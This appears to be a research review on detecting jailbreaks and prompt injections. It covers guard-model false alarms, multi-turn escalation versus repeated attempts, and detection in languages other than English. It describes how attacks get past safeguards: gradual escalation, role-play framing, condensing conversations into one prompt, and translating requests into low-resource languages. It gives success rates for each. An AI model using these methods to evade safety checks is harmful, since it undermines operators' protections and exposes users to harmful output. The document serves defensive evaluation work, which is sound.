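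Maple and colleagues suggest that refusing prompts with known jailbreak characteristics could make systems more resilient with little loss of socially beneficial uses. This seems right for a message that tells a model it no longer has any rules, since few honest users need to write one, but it is much less convincing for a request to play a pirate. The researchers say they may later test refusals triggered by a jailbreak's form separately from those triggered by its content.

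### False alarms on harmless prompts

Some datasets used to train and test detectors label prompts as attacks based on their form alone. *JavelinGuard* (2025) gives an example from WildGuardTest, a widely used benchmark. The user asks about translating a historical novel, says it is for a class assignment, asks the model to imagine being a famous linguist, and tells it to override all earlier requests. The prompt uses at least three techniques from the Sapienza taxonomy but contains nothing harmful. WildGuardTest labels it a jailbreak, which *JavelinGuard* calls a mistake. A detector that flags this prompt would be scored as correct, so a benchmark with such labels can reward false alarms.

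Research on prompt injection has measured the problem more directly. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material a model will read, such as a web page, and it often uses the same phrases as a jailbreak. *InjecGuard* (2024) presents NotInject, a test made entirely of harmless prompts. Its researchers found words that were much more common in known attacks than in ordinary prompts, removed the irrelevant ones, and had language models write harmless sentences containing the rest. The test has 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

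*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several guard models on this test, including its own, LLaDA-Guard. The table gives the number and share of the 113 harmless sentences that each model flagged.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| ShieldGemma | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| WildGuard | 1 (0.88%) | 3 (2.65%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 (0%) | 4 (3.54%) |
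| Granite | 2 (1.77%) | 12 (10.62%) |

The numbers are small, and only Granite's increase is clearly more than chance. Still, they show that suspicious words can add up to a false alarm even in a harmless sentence, and that this is avoidable. A perfect score on NotInject is not enough by itself, because a detector that never flagged anything would also get one.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) helps explain the false alarms. One detector in the study weighs the words in a prompt, so the researchers could see which words it associated with attacks. They looked for those words in 872 harmless but difficult prompts from outside sources, and found terms about overriding instructions in 22.7% of them and terms about systems, tools or context in 39.2%. People trying to defend against attacks are among the most likely to trigger such a detector. When a user asked for help writing a system prompt that would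 resist role hijacking, the detector gave the request an 85% probability of being an attack.

The researchers' two other detectors, which were harder to inspect, also flagged too many harmless prompts. GPT-5 should be much better than a word-weighing formula at distinguishing questions about attacks from actual attacks, so these results probably overstate the risk of false alarms for a large model with a taxonomy in its prompt.

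Detectors that look for attacks don't always raise more false alarms than detectors that look for harm. In tests reported in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), PromptGuard, which looks for attack patterns, flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation tool, which look for harmful content, flagged 0.1% and 2.2%. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6%, mainly because it was cautious in matching prompts against stored examples. A detector's design and the threshold its operator sets can evidently matter as much as what it looks for.

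None of these figures measures how often harmless fiction or role play is wrongly flagged. WildJailbreak comes closer because it includes harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. *MedRiskEval* (2025) tested a family of medical language models on the 210 harmless prompts in WildJailbreak's public test set. The models refused almost none of them, but most of the models also complied with about half of the harmful prompts, so they may have avoided false alarms mostly by refusing very little.

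With only 210 prompts, even a detector that raised no false alarms could have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 1.4%. That is too much uncertainty for a service where attacks are rare. Researchers also tend to pay less attention to false positives. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports them on WildJailbreak but describes recall and missed attacks as particularly relevant to jailbreak detection. Giarrusso and colleagues also prioritize recall.

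### An experiment that would settle the question

A better test would vary the technique and the harm independently. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) provides a good model. For each harmful request, its researchers wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, then presented both with and without a role-play wrapper. They were studying why main models stop refusing, but the same design would work for detectors. In the marmalade game, the four versions could look like this:

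| | Plain request | Request inside a story |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Asks for the secret word | Asks a fictional cook to reveal the secret word |
| Harmless | Asks what goes well on toast | Asks a fictional cook what goes well on toast |

Researchers would give the same detector four prompts: a short instruction, a general description of jailbreaks, a harm taxonomy and a technique taxonomy. The last three should be equally long. The detector would score each conversation, and the researchers would set a separate threshold for each prompt so that all four flagged the same share of real, harmless conversations, perhaps 1%. They would then compare recall across the four prompts.

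If the technique taxonomy still led by about 12 points, the list would be improving detection. If the lead disappeared, the original gain probably came from a greater general tendency to flag prompts. If the detector flagged the harmless story about the cook much more often than the plain question about toast, it would be reacting to the use of a story, regardless of its overall recall.

The test would need far more harmless conversations than attacks. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 harmless conversations for each prompt, or fewer if they used the same conversations for all four prompts. They should also include the infrastructure attacks that the Sapienza test left out, and add the system prompt to the detector's input to indicate that there is a secret to protect.

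## Is a multi-turn attack more than repeated attempts?

A user who wants the secret word can ask for it in twenty separate conversations, or spend twenty turns on a story about a cook and her toast. The story may work only because it also gives the user twenty chances. In that case, a defender needs a good single-message detector and a limit on retries. But if building up to the request achieves something that repetition doesn't, those measures may miss attacks, and the defender has more reason to read whole conversations.

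### The human jailbreaks of 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) made the issue prominent. By then, several defences had cut the success rate of automated attacks to almost zero, but their developers had tested them mainly on single prompts. Li, Han and colleagues commissioned experienced testers to attack four such defences, all applied to Llama 3 8B, through a chat window with no limit on turns.

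Each tester had up to 30 minutes per harmful request, and up to three testers could try the same request independently. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the apparent successes. On three of the defences, the testers' success rate over 240 requests was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, CYGNET, they succeeded with 70.4% of the requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks.

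The researchers published 537 successful jailbreak conversations as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset. The testers labelled each conversation with its dominant tactic from a fixed list. Giarrusso and colleagues count seven tactics in that list.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having several turns, because the multi-turn attackers were skilled people who could read each reply and change course, while the single-turn attackers were programs. Li, Han and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two. They report that 91.6% of the successful attacks on these requests took more than one turn, but nobody tried to get the same answers in one message. They also ran the defences without guard models, so their results don't show whether a detector would have caught the attacks.

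*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later replayed the MHJ prompts on five other models with none of the four defences. The prompts stayed fixed, even though the testers had written them in response to another model's replies. The table shows the share of attacks that worked within one try and within ten, according to two automated judges.

| Main model | Llama Guard, 1 try | Llama Guard, 10 tries | GPT-4o mini, 1 try | GPT-4o mini, 10 tries |
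|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.3% | 60.8% | 4.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.7% | 71.3% | 16.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 77.5% | 51.2% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.1% | 65.2% | 67.8% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.2% | 55.7% | 70.1% | 82.9% |

The old attacks still worked on these newer models, but the measured rate depended heavily on the judge and the number of tries.

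### The case for repetition

Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, make the sceptical case. They argue that the success of multi-turn attacks resembles repeated sampling, in which an attacker keeps trying until something works, and that it follows the curve

$$S(k) = A - B\,e^{-ck}.$$

Here *k* is the number of attempts, and *S(k)* is the share of harmful requests that have succeeded within *k* attempts. *A* is the ceiling that *S(k)* approaches as *k* grows. *B* is the gap between *A* and the curve's value at *k* = 0, and *c* sets how quickly that gap closes.

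With the invented values *A* = 0.8, *B* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.5, the success rate is 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.607, or about 38%, after one attempt, 54% after two, 74% after five and just under 80% after ten. The second attempt adds 17 percentage points and the fifth adds only 4.

Repeated sampling produces this curve under simple assumptions. Suppose that a share *A* of requests can succeed at all, and that each attempt at one of them works with probability *p*, independently of the others. After *k* attempts, the share that has succeeded is

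$$A\bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr),$$

which is the same formula with *B* equal to *A* and *e*<sup>−*c*</sup> equal to 1 − *p*.

Repeated attempts could explain much of the higher success rate of multi-turn attacks. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated attack, reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% for single-turn attempts. If each turn were an independent attempt with a 35% chance of success, five turns would succeed 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, of the time, so the four extra attempts alone would account for the difference.

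That assumption overstates how much retries help, though, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. In the MHJ replay on Llama 3.1, 48.8% of attacks worked on the first try, according to Llama Guard. Independent retries would have raised this to 96.5% after five tries, but the actual figure was 71.9%. Retries alone would therefore probably give *AutoAdv* less than 88%, so the conversation itself may also help.

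A good fit to the curve doesn't show whether gradual escalation is more than repetition either, because many processes rise quickly and then level off. If escalation succeeded on a steady fraction of the remaining requests at each turn, its success rate would follow the same formula. To show that escalation is only repetition, researchers have to compare the two with equal numbers of attempts.

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five automated multi-turn attacks under the same limits, first allowing up to 50 exchanges with the main model, then at most ten with no restarts. On GPT-4o, ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, so much of its success had come from extra attempts. The success rate of Crescendo, the gradual attack on which GradSafe did badly, rose from 74.2% to 79.3%.

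In another test, they ran Crescendo's single strategy up to 15 times with random variation. It eventually succeeded about as often as X-Teaming, an attack that plans a different strategy for each run. This suggests that repeating one strategy can replace planning different ones. But each repeat was a whole conversation, and the benchmark included no single-turn attacks, so the test doesn't show that repeating single messages would work as well.

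### The case for escalation

The best evidence on the other side comes from the 2026 survey of multi-turn jailbreaks by a different team, Li and colleagues. They tried 100 harmful requests on four models, using three attacks. In the direct attack, they asked once. In the persistent attack, they repeated the request up to ten times, rewording it slightly after refusals. In the escalating attack, called Foot-in-the-Door (FITD), they started with safe, related topics and approached the request gradually over at most ten turns.

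| Main model | Direct | Persistent | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

The gap between persistence and escalation is at least 35 points on every model, far too large to be chance with 100 requests.

Persistence succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-4o, much less often than independent retries would have. At 12% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed about 72% of the time, almost exactly the rate for escalation. One likely reason for the gap is that GPT-4o tends to refuse the same requests every time. Another is that the attempts formed one conversation, so GPT-4o's earlier refusals were in its context when it answered again. An attacker who resamples would start a new conversation each time and could use role play or another technique in every attempt. The experiment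 therefore shows that escalation beats persistence within one conversation, which is a weaker attack than resampling.

Li and colleagues also controlled for conversation length in a test of another attack, using 50 final requests and seven models. In each conversation, a series of other questions came before the final request. These questions became steadily more malicious in one version, stayed mild in another, and came in random order in the third. All three versions had the same number of turns.

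| Main model | Rising | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The rising version matched or beat the mild and random versions on every model, but only on Llama 3 did it beat both by a wide margin. It tied with the mild version on both Vicuna models and with the random version on Mistral, and on Qwen2 it led the mild version by two requests out of 50. The survey nevertheless describes the rising version as strongest across all models. It also describes the gap as most pronounced on well-defended models such as ChatGLM and Llama 3, although the lead over the mild version on ChatGLM was only four requests.

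The ties look odd because in all three, the tied versions also have the same average harm score to two decimal places, which separate runs would rarely produce. There may be a copying error, or the versions may have shared some runs. Results also varied between experiments. When the team tested a similar rising order again, success was 96% instead of 74% on ChatGLM, and 68% instead of 82% on Llama 3. An eight-point lead is therefore weak evidence, since results from similar set-ups can differ by 22 points.

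On five of the seven models, the success rate of mild questions was within ten points of that of escalating ones. This matters for detectors that look for a trend, because an attack that stays mild until the last message would never receive the increase that Corll's formula gives for rising scores.

Other experiments in the survey suggest that repetition and gradual build-up both help. ActorAttack approaches a harmful request through several framings and builds up to it within each one. Adding framings raised its success, but by less and less, as expected from the sampling curve. Li and colleagues interpret the extra framings mainly as more chances to find one that works. Removing the build-up within each framing reduced success substantially, so the attack depended on more than the number of chances.

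Learning from refusals also helps. With equal limits on turns and retries, an attack with one fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests to GPT-4o. A version that had several plans and used a language model to revise its approach succeeded on 82%. But an attacker who sends single messages can learn from refusals too, so this advantage isn't specific to multi-turn attacks.

### Comparing one turn with several

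*MultiBreak* contains 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims. Song and colleagues found that these attacks succeeded more often on the first try than single prompts written for the same aims, and that the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts were weakest, six-turn attacks raised success by up to 44.8%.

The scripts had other advantages besides their length. Song's team repeatedly retrained the models that wrote the scripts on successful examples, and kept scripts that had worked across several models and judges. A separate program, ADV-LLM, wrote the single prompts, and the paper describes no similar selection for them. Choosing the five weakest categories also exaggerates the improvement, because some probably did badly partly by chance.

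*M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn attacks into single prompts, an experiment that Li, Han and colleagues had suggested. Kim later used the same compression method for detection. The condensed prompts succeeded about as often as the original conversations, or more often, so the back-and-forth was evidently not essential once someone had worked out what to write.

A multi-turn attack is still more than repeated attempts, because the condensed prompt contains the whole build-up, which a simple repeat of the request does not. But condensing the conversation does weaken the link between organized intent and the number of turns, since an attacker could develop an approach over a long conversation and then send it as one message. A conversation-level detector would have no extra history to read, but a single-message detector could judge the whole attack from that message.

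### Differences in measurement

The measured success rate of FITD, the attack behind the 71% figure, depends heavily on the judge. When Zhang and colleagues ran FITD on GPT-4o with FITD's own judge, it succeeded 86.8% of the time. When they required three judges to agree, the rate fell to 17.6%. Crescendo's rate fell much less, from 74.2% to 64.8%.

Li and colleagues did not use FITD's scoring. They had GPT-4o rate each reply from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as success, so the same drop may not apply. They also scored all three approaches the same way. A lenient judge could still favour escalation, because an escalating attack makes milder versions of the request first. The judge might give a full answer to one of those a high score, and one high-scoring reply was enough to count as success. The persistent attack could not benefit in this way because it asked only for the forbidden answer.

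The same problem affects *MultiBreak*. Its first-try success rate on the DeepSeek model was 83.3% when judged by Llama Guard and 26.6% when judged by GPT-4o mini. When people checked a sample of that model's replies, they found that Llama Guard marked 60% of the harmless ones as harmful, while GPT-4o mini's verdict matched the human one on only 13.4% of replies. A difference in success rate between one turn and six is hard to interpret when changing the judge can shift the rate by more than 50 percentage points.

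The studies also limited attempts in different ways. The MHJ testers had a time limit, *AutoAdv* compared five turns with one, and Li and colleagues limited the number of turns. FITD retries a turn when the model refuses, so ten turns may involve more than ten messages. The persistent attack had at most ten retries.

The answer may also depend on the main model. The strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues tested succeeded 99% of the time on Ministral 3 8B and 18% on Claude Haiku 4.5. If almost any attack works on a model, escalation can't do much better than repetition. The difference could be large on a well-defended model, but most of the direct comparisons used older or smaller models.

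### What each answer would mean for a detector

If multi-turn attacks succeed mainly through repetition, fairly simple measures should work well. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attacker makes ten independent attempts (all the numbers here are invented). The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. A detector that blocks 80% of attempts, whether or not they would have worked, cuts this to 18%. If the service also suspends the account after three blocks, the chance falls to about 7%.

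Real attempts are not independent, since a message that gets past the detector once will probably get past it again. Attackers can also open new accounts, and suspending accounts after three blocks would also suspend some honest users who reword a harmless question after a false alarm. Even so, repeated attempts produce blocks and refusals that a service can count.

An escalating attack may not include any failed attempts. If nine turns look harmless and the tenth obtains the forbidden answer, a limit on retries won't stop it, and a detector that reads one turn at a time has only the tenth turn in which to catch it. Li and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms limited to single turns are structurally insufficient.

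Their experiments don't establish that for detectors, because they included no detector and measured whether the main model complied. Even if the earlier turns make the main model more willing to answer, an output detector that reads only the final exchange could still catch the answer, unless the answer looks harmless without those turns.

A guardrail that reads the conversation can still fail to stop an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested their strongest attack against NBF, a guardrail designed to follow a dialogue as it develops. The attack succeeded 84.1% of the time on Llama 3 70B, compared with 88.7% in their main test without defences. On GPT-4o the figures were 81.1% and 84.3%.

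### A test that would decide

A fair test would give the same attacker model the same harmful requests and the same number of messages to the main model, counting every retry. It would compare four approaches:

- repeating the plain request in new conversations
- trying a different single-message jailbreak in each new conversation, with revisions after refusals
- building up to the request within one conversation
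- condensing that conversation into a single message and sending it repeatedly

People would judge the replies against the original request without knowing which approach had produced them. The researchers would then plot success against the number of messages. If single-message jailbreaks succeeded about as often as the build-up, repetition would explain the success of multi-turn attacks, but if they levelled off well below it, the build-up would also be contributing. The test would need almost 400 requests per approach, or probably fewer if every approach used the same ones, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 60%. The comparison of direct, persistent and escalating attacks used 100 requests.

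The researchers would also have to run two detectors on the transcripts, one that reads only the current message and reply and one that reads the whole conversation, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of real, harmless conversations. The build-up might work better than repetition on the main model, while the detector that reads only the current exchange still caught both kinds of attack equally often. A defender would then have little reason to use the detector that reads the whole conversation, even though the sceptics were wrong about why the attacks work.

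## Does detection learned in English work in other languages?

Early research on jailbreaks in other languages tested the models that answer users rather than detectors. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. The researchers grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train models. High-resource languages such as Italian each make up more than 1%, and low-resource languages such as Swahili less than 0.1%. The table shows how often two OpenAI models gave unsafe replies to the plain prompts.

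| Language of the prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource | 14.9% | 10.2% |

People who simply asked in a low-resource language were about three times as likely to get an unsafe answer as those who asked in a high-resource one. The English rates are based on unsafe answers to only two or three of 315 prompts.

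Deng and colleagues then added a popular jailbreak instruction, in English, to every prompt. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72.1% for English prompts and 80.9% on average for the other nine languages. GPT-4's rates were 28.3% and 40.7%. The instruction therefore mattered much more than the language of the request. Because the instruction was always in English, an English-only detector might still have caught it.

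*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a larger effect, found in the same year as Deng's tests. When Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, the rate at which the prompts bypassed one widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. The rate was much lower for languages with more training data. Attackers also benefit from being able to choose the language. In Deng's tests, GPT-4 answered 27.3% of the plain prompts unsafely in at least one of the nine languages, although its average rate of unsafe replies across them was only 6%.

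Many newer models have a smaller gap, at least in widely written languages. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on harmful prompts in English and eight other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai. Llama 3.1 405B gave unsafe replies to 4.1% of the English prompts and 6.0% of the others. Gemma 3 27B did slightly better outside English. But a small Nemotron model with its reasoning switched off gave unsafe replies to 2.9% of the English prompts and 32.7% of the others. These results don't update the 2023 findings on languages such as Zulu or Swahili.

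Joshi and colleagues also used their own guard model to judge the replies. If the guard model misses harmful replies in Hindi, the main model will look safer in Hindi than it is.

### When the detector is the weak point

An attack has to get past both the detector and the main model, so mismatched generalization is most dangerous in languages that the main model reads well but the detector reads badly.

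A failed attack in another language is weak evidence of safety. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested Google's models against prompt injections, warns against mistaking a model that follows instructions poorly for a secure one. Translation could also weaken the attack itself, because automated attacks search for wording that works and a translator replaces that wording. An experiment that only translates English attacks may therefore underestimate an attacker who develops attacks in the other language.

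Sabadin and colleagues tested detectors on hate-speech cases in 11 languages that native speakers had written or checked. Some cases were hateful but contained no slur, profanity or explicit insult. Others looked hateful but were harmless, such as a message that quotes hate speech to condemn it. The table gives results for two multilingual guard models, PolyGuard and the larger version of Qwen3Guard, in four of the languages. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

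| Language | Hate missed: Qwen3Guard | Hate missed: PolyGuard | Harmless flagged: Qwen3Guard | Harmless flagged: PolyGuard | AUC: Qwen3Guard | AUC: PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Italian | 11.4% | 1.4% | 26.1% | 59.1% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 69.0% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 56.7% | 0.54 | 0.54 |

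PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard both performed close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. PolyGuard missed less hate than Qwen3Guard, mainly because it flagged far more text, hateful or not. The smaller Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.73 in English, 0.55 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi. The larger version did a good deal better in English but hardly any better in the other two.

Hate speech isn't a jailbreak, and these guard models are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, so the test falls outside their intended use. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds the kind of system they recommend. Still, native speakers who labelled the same cases did much better than the models in both languages, so the cases were not too ambiguous to label.

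### Translating the input into English

The simplest remedy is to translate each message into English, run an English detector on the translation, and apply the verdict to the original message. The operator needs no safety data in other languages and can use the best English detector available. However, translation requires extra computation, adds some delay, and can lose information. In an Italian version of the marmalade game, a translator could reasonably turn *marmellata* into "jam", and a simple check for the English secret word would then miss the leak.

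The translator must also be able to translate harmful text without refusing. Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate for their training data partly because language models sometimes refused to translate.

The most useful evidence on this remedy comes from *PL-Guard*, a Polish benchmark that Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) built for another purpose. They assembled 900 prompts and replies with human-reviewed labels, 50 for each of 14 hazards and 200 that were safe, and machine-translated the whole set into English. They then tested several detectors on both versions without further training. The table gives each detector's macro F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for safe and unsafe items.

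| Detector | Polish original | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.840 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.826 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.810 | 0.742 |

All three did worse on the translation, even though Polish isn't among the eight languages Llama Guard 3 officially supports. Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't check the translations by hand, so a better translator might reduce the loss.

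Translation did help on IndicSafe, a set of safety examples from India. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tested their multilingual classifier on the original text and on an English translation, and its F1 rose from 81.8% to 84.9%. PolyGuard scored 91.4% on the same translation, almost ten points higher than CREST on the original text. Translation seems to help when the available detector performs poorly in the original language, or when a much better one exists for English.

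### Training on translated examples

Another remedy is to translate the training data, so that the finished detector can classify messages in their original language. PolyGuard was trained on 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, which combine real conversations between people and models with machine translations of WildGuard's English training examples. The version in the hate-speech test has seven billion parameters and generates its verdict as text, as a language model would.

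Qwen3Guard is also a family of language models, and it reportedly covers 119 languages. That test included versions with 0.6 billion and eight billion parameters. Like PolyGuard's, its multilingual data relies heavily on machine translation from English. The detector can therefore accept text in any listed language, but this doesn't guarantee that it detects harm in that language.

Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, tested Qwen3Guard on LinguaSafe, a multilingual benchmark of harmful content. Its average F1 was 75.9% in English, 75.7% across six other languages, and 73.2% in Arabic. But the same model family scored close to chance on the native-checked Arabic hate speech. The task probably explains much of the difference, since recognizing a plainly harmful request takes less understanding than telling implied hate from criticism of hate.

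PolyGuard's gap was clear in the hate-speech test. Its AUC was 0.87 in English and averaged 0.75 in the other ten languages.

Singh and colleagues' own detector shows both the benefits and the limits of translated training data. They fine-tuned Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on safety examples in 12 languages, many of them translated. The table compares the model's F1 scores on PolyGuard's test prompts, a mix of plain and adversarial requests, before and after fine-tuning.

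| Model | English | Average of 11 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before safety training | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 after safety training | 84.6% | 80.0% |

The training raised both scores by slightly under four points, leaving a gap of nearly five. On LinguaSafe, the trained model scored 71.3% in English and 71.2% in other languages. Whether a detector appears equally good in every language therefore depends partly on the test.

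### Training on a few languages and relying on transfer

CREST tries to avoid collecting or translating training data for every language. It uses XLM-R, an encoder that turns text into lists of numbers and that learned from ordinary writing in 100 languages. Bansal and Mishra assumed that if XLM-R represents two languages similarly, safety training in one should help in the other. They proceeded in four steps:

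1. They translated MultiJail into all 100 languages, ran the translations through XLM-R, and averaged the results for each language.
2. An algorithm sorted the languages into eight clusters according to how close these averages were.
3. They picked one or two high-resource languages from each cluster, 13 in all, and translated about 30,000 English training examples into them.
4. They trained XLM-R, with a small classifier on top, to label each text safe or unsafe.

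The larger version has about 560 million parameters. Its average F1 was 86.3% on six English safety benchmarks, which mostly test for harmful content, and 84.8% on machine translations of them into 11 low-resource languages it had not seen during safety training. No language fell below 82.6%. The average gap was 1.6 points, but it was 4.4 points on JBB-Behaviors, one of the benchmarks with the lowest English scores.

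A version of CREST trained only on Hindi scored 86.1% on Sindhi, while a version trained directly on translated Sindhi scored 85.6%. This is consistent with transfer, but the translated Sindhi may also have been poor. Training on a language from the same cluster as the test languages helped, though not always by much. On six languages from the Indic cluster, training on Hindi beat training on Chinese by 3.6 points. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, training on Chinese beat training on Hindi by only 0.8 points. Comparing CREST with a version trained on 13 randomly chosen languages would show how much the clustering contributes.

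The opposite strategy is to build a detector for one language. Krasnodębska and colleagues fine-tuned HerBERT, a small Polish model, on 6,487 examples with human-reviewed labels. It scored 0.927 on their Polish test, compared with 0.924 for PolyGuard. When they added typos and altered characters to the test, HerBERT's score fell to 0.913 and PolyGuard's to 0.882. HerBERT had an advantage because its training and test examples came from the same collection.

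HerBERT, the Polish specialist, didn't transfer well to English. After training on more Polish data, it scored 0.828 on a Polish translation of WildGuard's test set and 0.637 on the English original. A service that supports 40 languages would need many such detectors, along with a way to choose the right one for a message that mixes two languages.

### Adapting the examples to a culture

A fluent translation can still make no sense in the target culture. A joke that insults a minority in the United States may mean little in Thailand, where such jokes target other groups. CultureGuard tries to fix this by adapting examples before translating them. A language model first separates examples that depend on a culture from general ones, such as a request for help robbing a house. Another model then rewrites the cultural examples in English, changing names, festivals, food or the group under attack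 to suit the target culture. Several models vote on the new safety label, and the pipeline keeps an example only if the vote matches the original label.

Google Translate then converts the text into the target language and back into English. If a detector labels the two English versions differently, the pipeline discards the example. Another language model filters out poor translations. Joshi and colleagues added some synthetic jailbreaks and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting 386,661 examples in nine languages.

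They also trained intermediate versions, which show how much each step contributes. The scores below are average F1 over the nine languages, including English.

| Training data | Eight sets of multilingual safety tests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English only (earlier model) | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| Translated examples | 81.7% | 86.8% |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.8% | 88.5% |
| With synthetic jailbreaks as well | 83.1% | 91.5% |
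| With quality filtering as well | 84.2% | 91.8% |

Average scores on the general tests rose by more than 17 points when training moved from English to translated examples, and by about one more with cultural adaptation. Of the later changes, adding synthetic jailbreaks made the largest difference on the jailbreak test, partly because the same generator produced the test jailbreaks. These averages combine English with the other languages, so they don't measure the gap between English and the rest. In a separate experiment, most of the benefit of multilingual training came with the first four training languages. Average F1 on prompts in 17 languages rose from 79.1% with two training languages to 84.3% with four, and only to 85.3% with twelve.

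Culture may still matter even though adaptation brought only a small gain. The rewriting model sometimes changed only a name or returned the text unchanged. The pipeline also starts from American-style hazard categories, so it can replace one insulted group with another but will rarely find a harm outside those categories.

In *IndicGuard* (June 2026), Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on English and ten Indic languages, with about 25,000 training examples in each. They took the examples from CultureGuard's dataset, translating the general examples and jailbreaks from English and the cultural examples from Hindi. An example about social identity could therefore be written in English, adapted for India, and translated into Hindi and then Tamil, without anyone in Tamil Nadu having written it. This method is very different from collecting the insults and threats that Tamil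 speakers actually use.

### Plain requests and jailbreaks

A detector can catch plain harmful requests in another language and still miss jailbreaks in that language. The Polish and Indic tests report results for the two separately. The F1 scores in the table are best compared within a row because they come from different formulas and tests.

| Detector and test | English | Other languages | Gap in points |
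|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, plain items, Polish | 84.2% | 83.7% | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, adversarial items, Polish | 72.7% | 72.8% | −0.1 |
| IndicGuard, general harm, ten trained languages | 87.2% | 86.7% | 0.5 |
| IndicGuard, jailbreaks, ten trained languages | 95.1% | 91.9% | 3.2 |
| IndicGuard, general harm, six untrained languages | 87.2% | 77.8% | 9.4 |
| IndicGuard, jailbreaks, six untrained languages | 95.1% | 84.8% | 10.3 |

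Adversarial wording lowered Llama Guard 3's score by about 11 points in both English and Polish, while switching from English to Polish barely lowered it. A defender of a Polish service who had to choose would do better to improve jailbreak detection than to improve the detector's Polish. This advice may not apply to languages such as Zulu, which have much less training text than Polish.

With IndicGuard, the gap between English and other languages was larger for jailbreaks than for general harm. The detector scored lower on jailbreak prompts in all ten trained languages than in English, whereas on general harm it scored slightly higher in Hindi and Gujarati. When it judged replies instead of prompts, the jailbreak gap shrank from 3.2 points to 1.3, which is another reason to check outputs. The gap may have shrunk because translation obscures tricks that depend on exact wording but leaves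 harmful answers recognizable.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard raised no false alarms on XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts with alarming words. But they give accuracies of 100% on safe prompts, 58.57% on unsafe prompts and 58.67% overall, which are consistent only if almost every prompt counted as unsafe. The lack of false alarms is therefore weak evidence of how often the detector would block honest speakers of Hindi or Tamil.

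### What translated tests leave out

CREST, CultureGuard and IndicGuard were all trained on machine translations and tested largely on them too. Machine translations can have a formal tone or English word order, so a detector can do well on translated Tamil even if it handles Tamil written by people poorly. Testing on translations will therefore make the gap in detection between English and other languages look too small.

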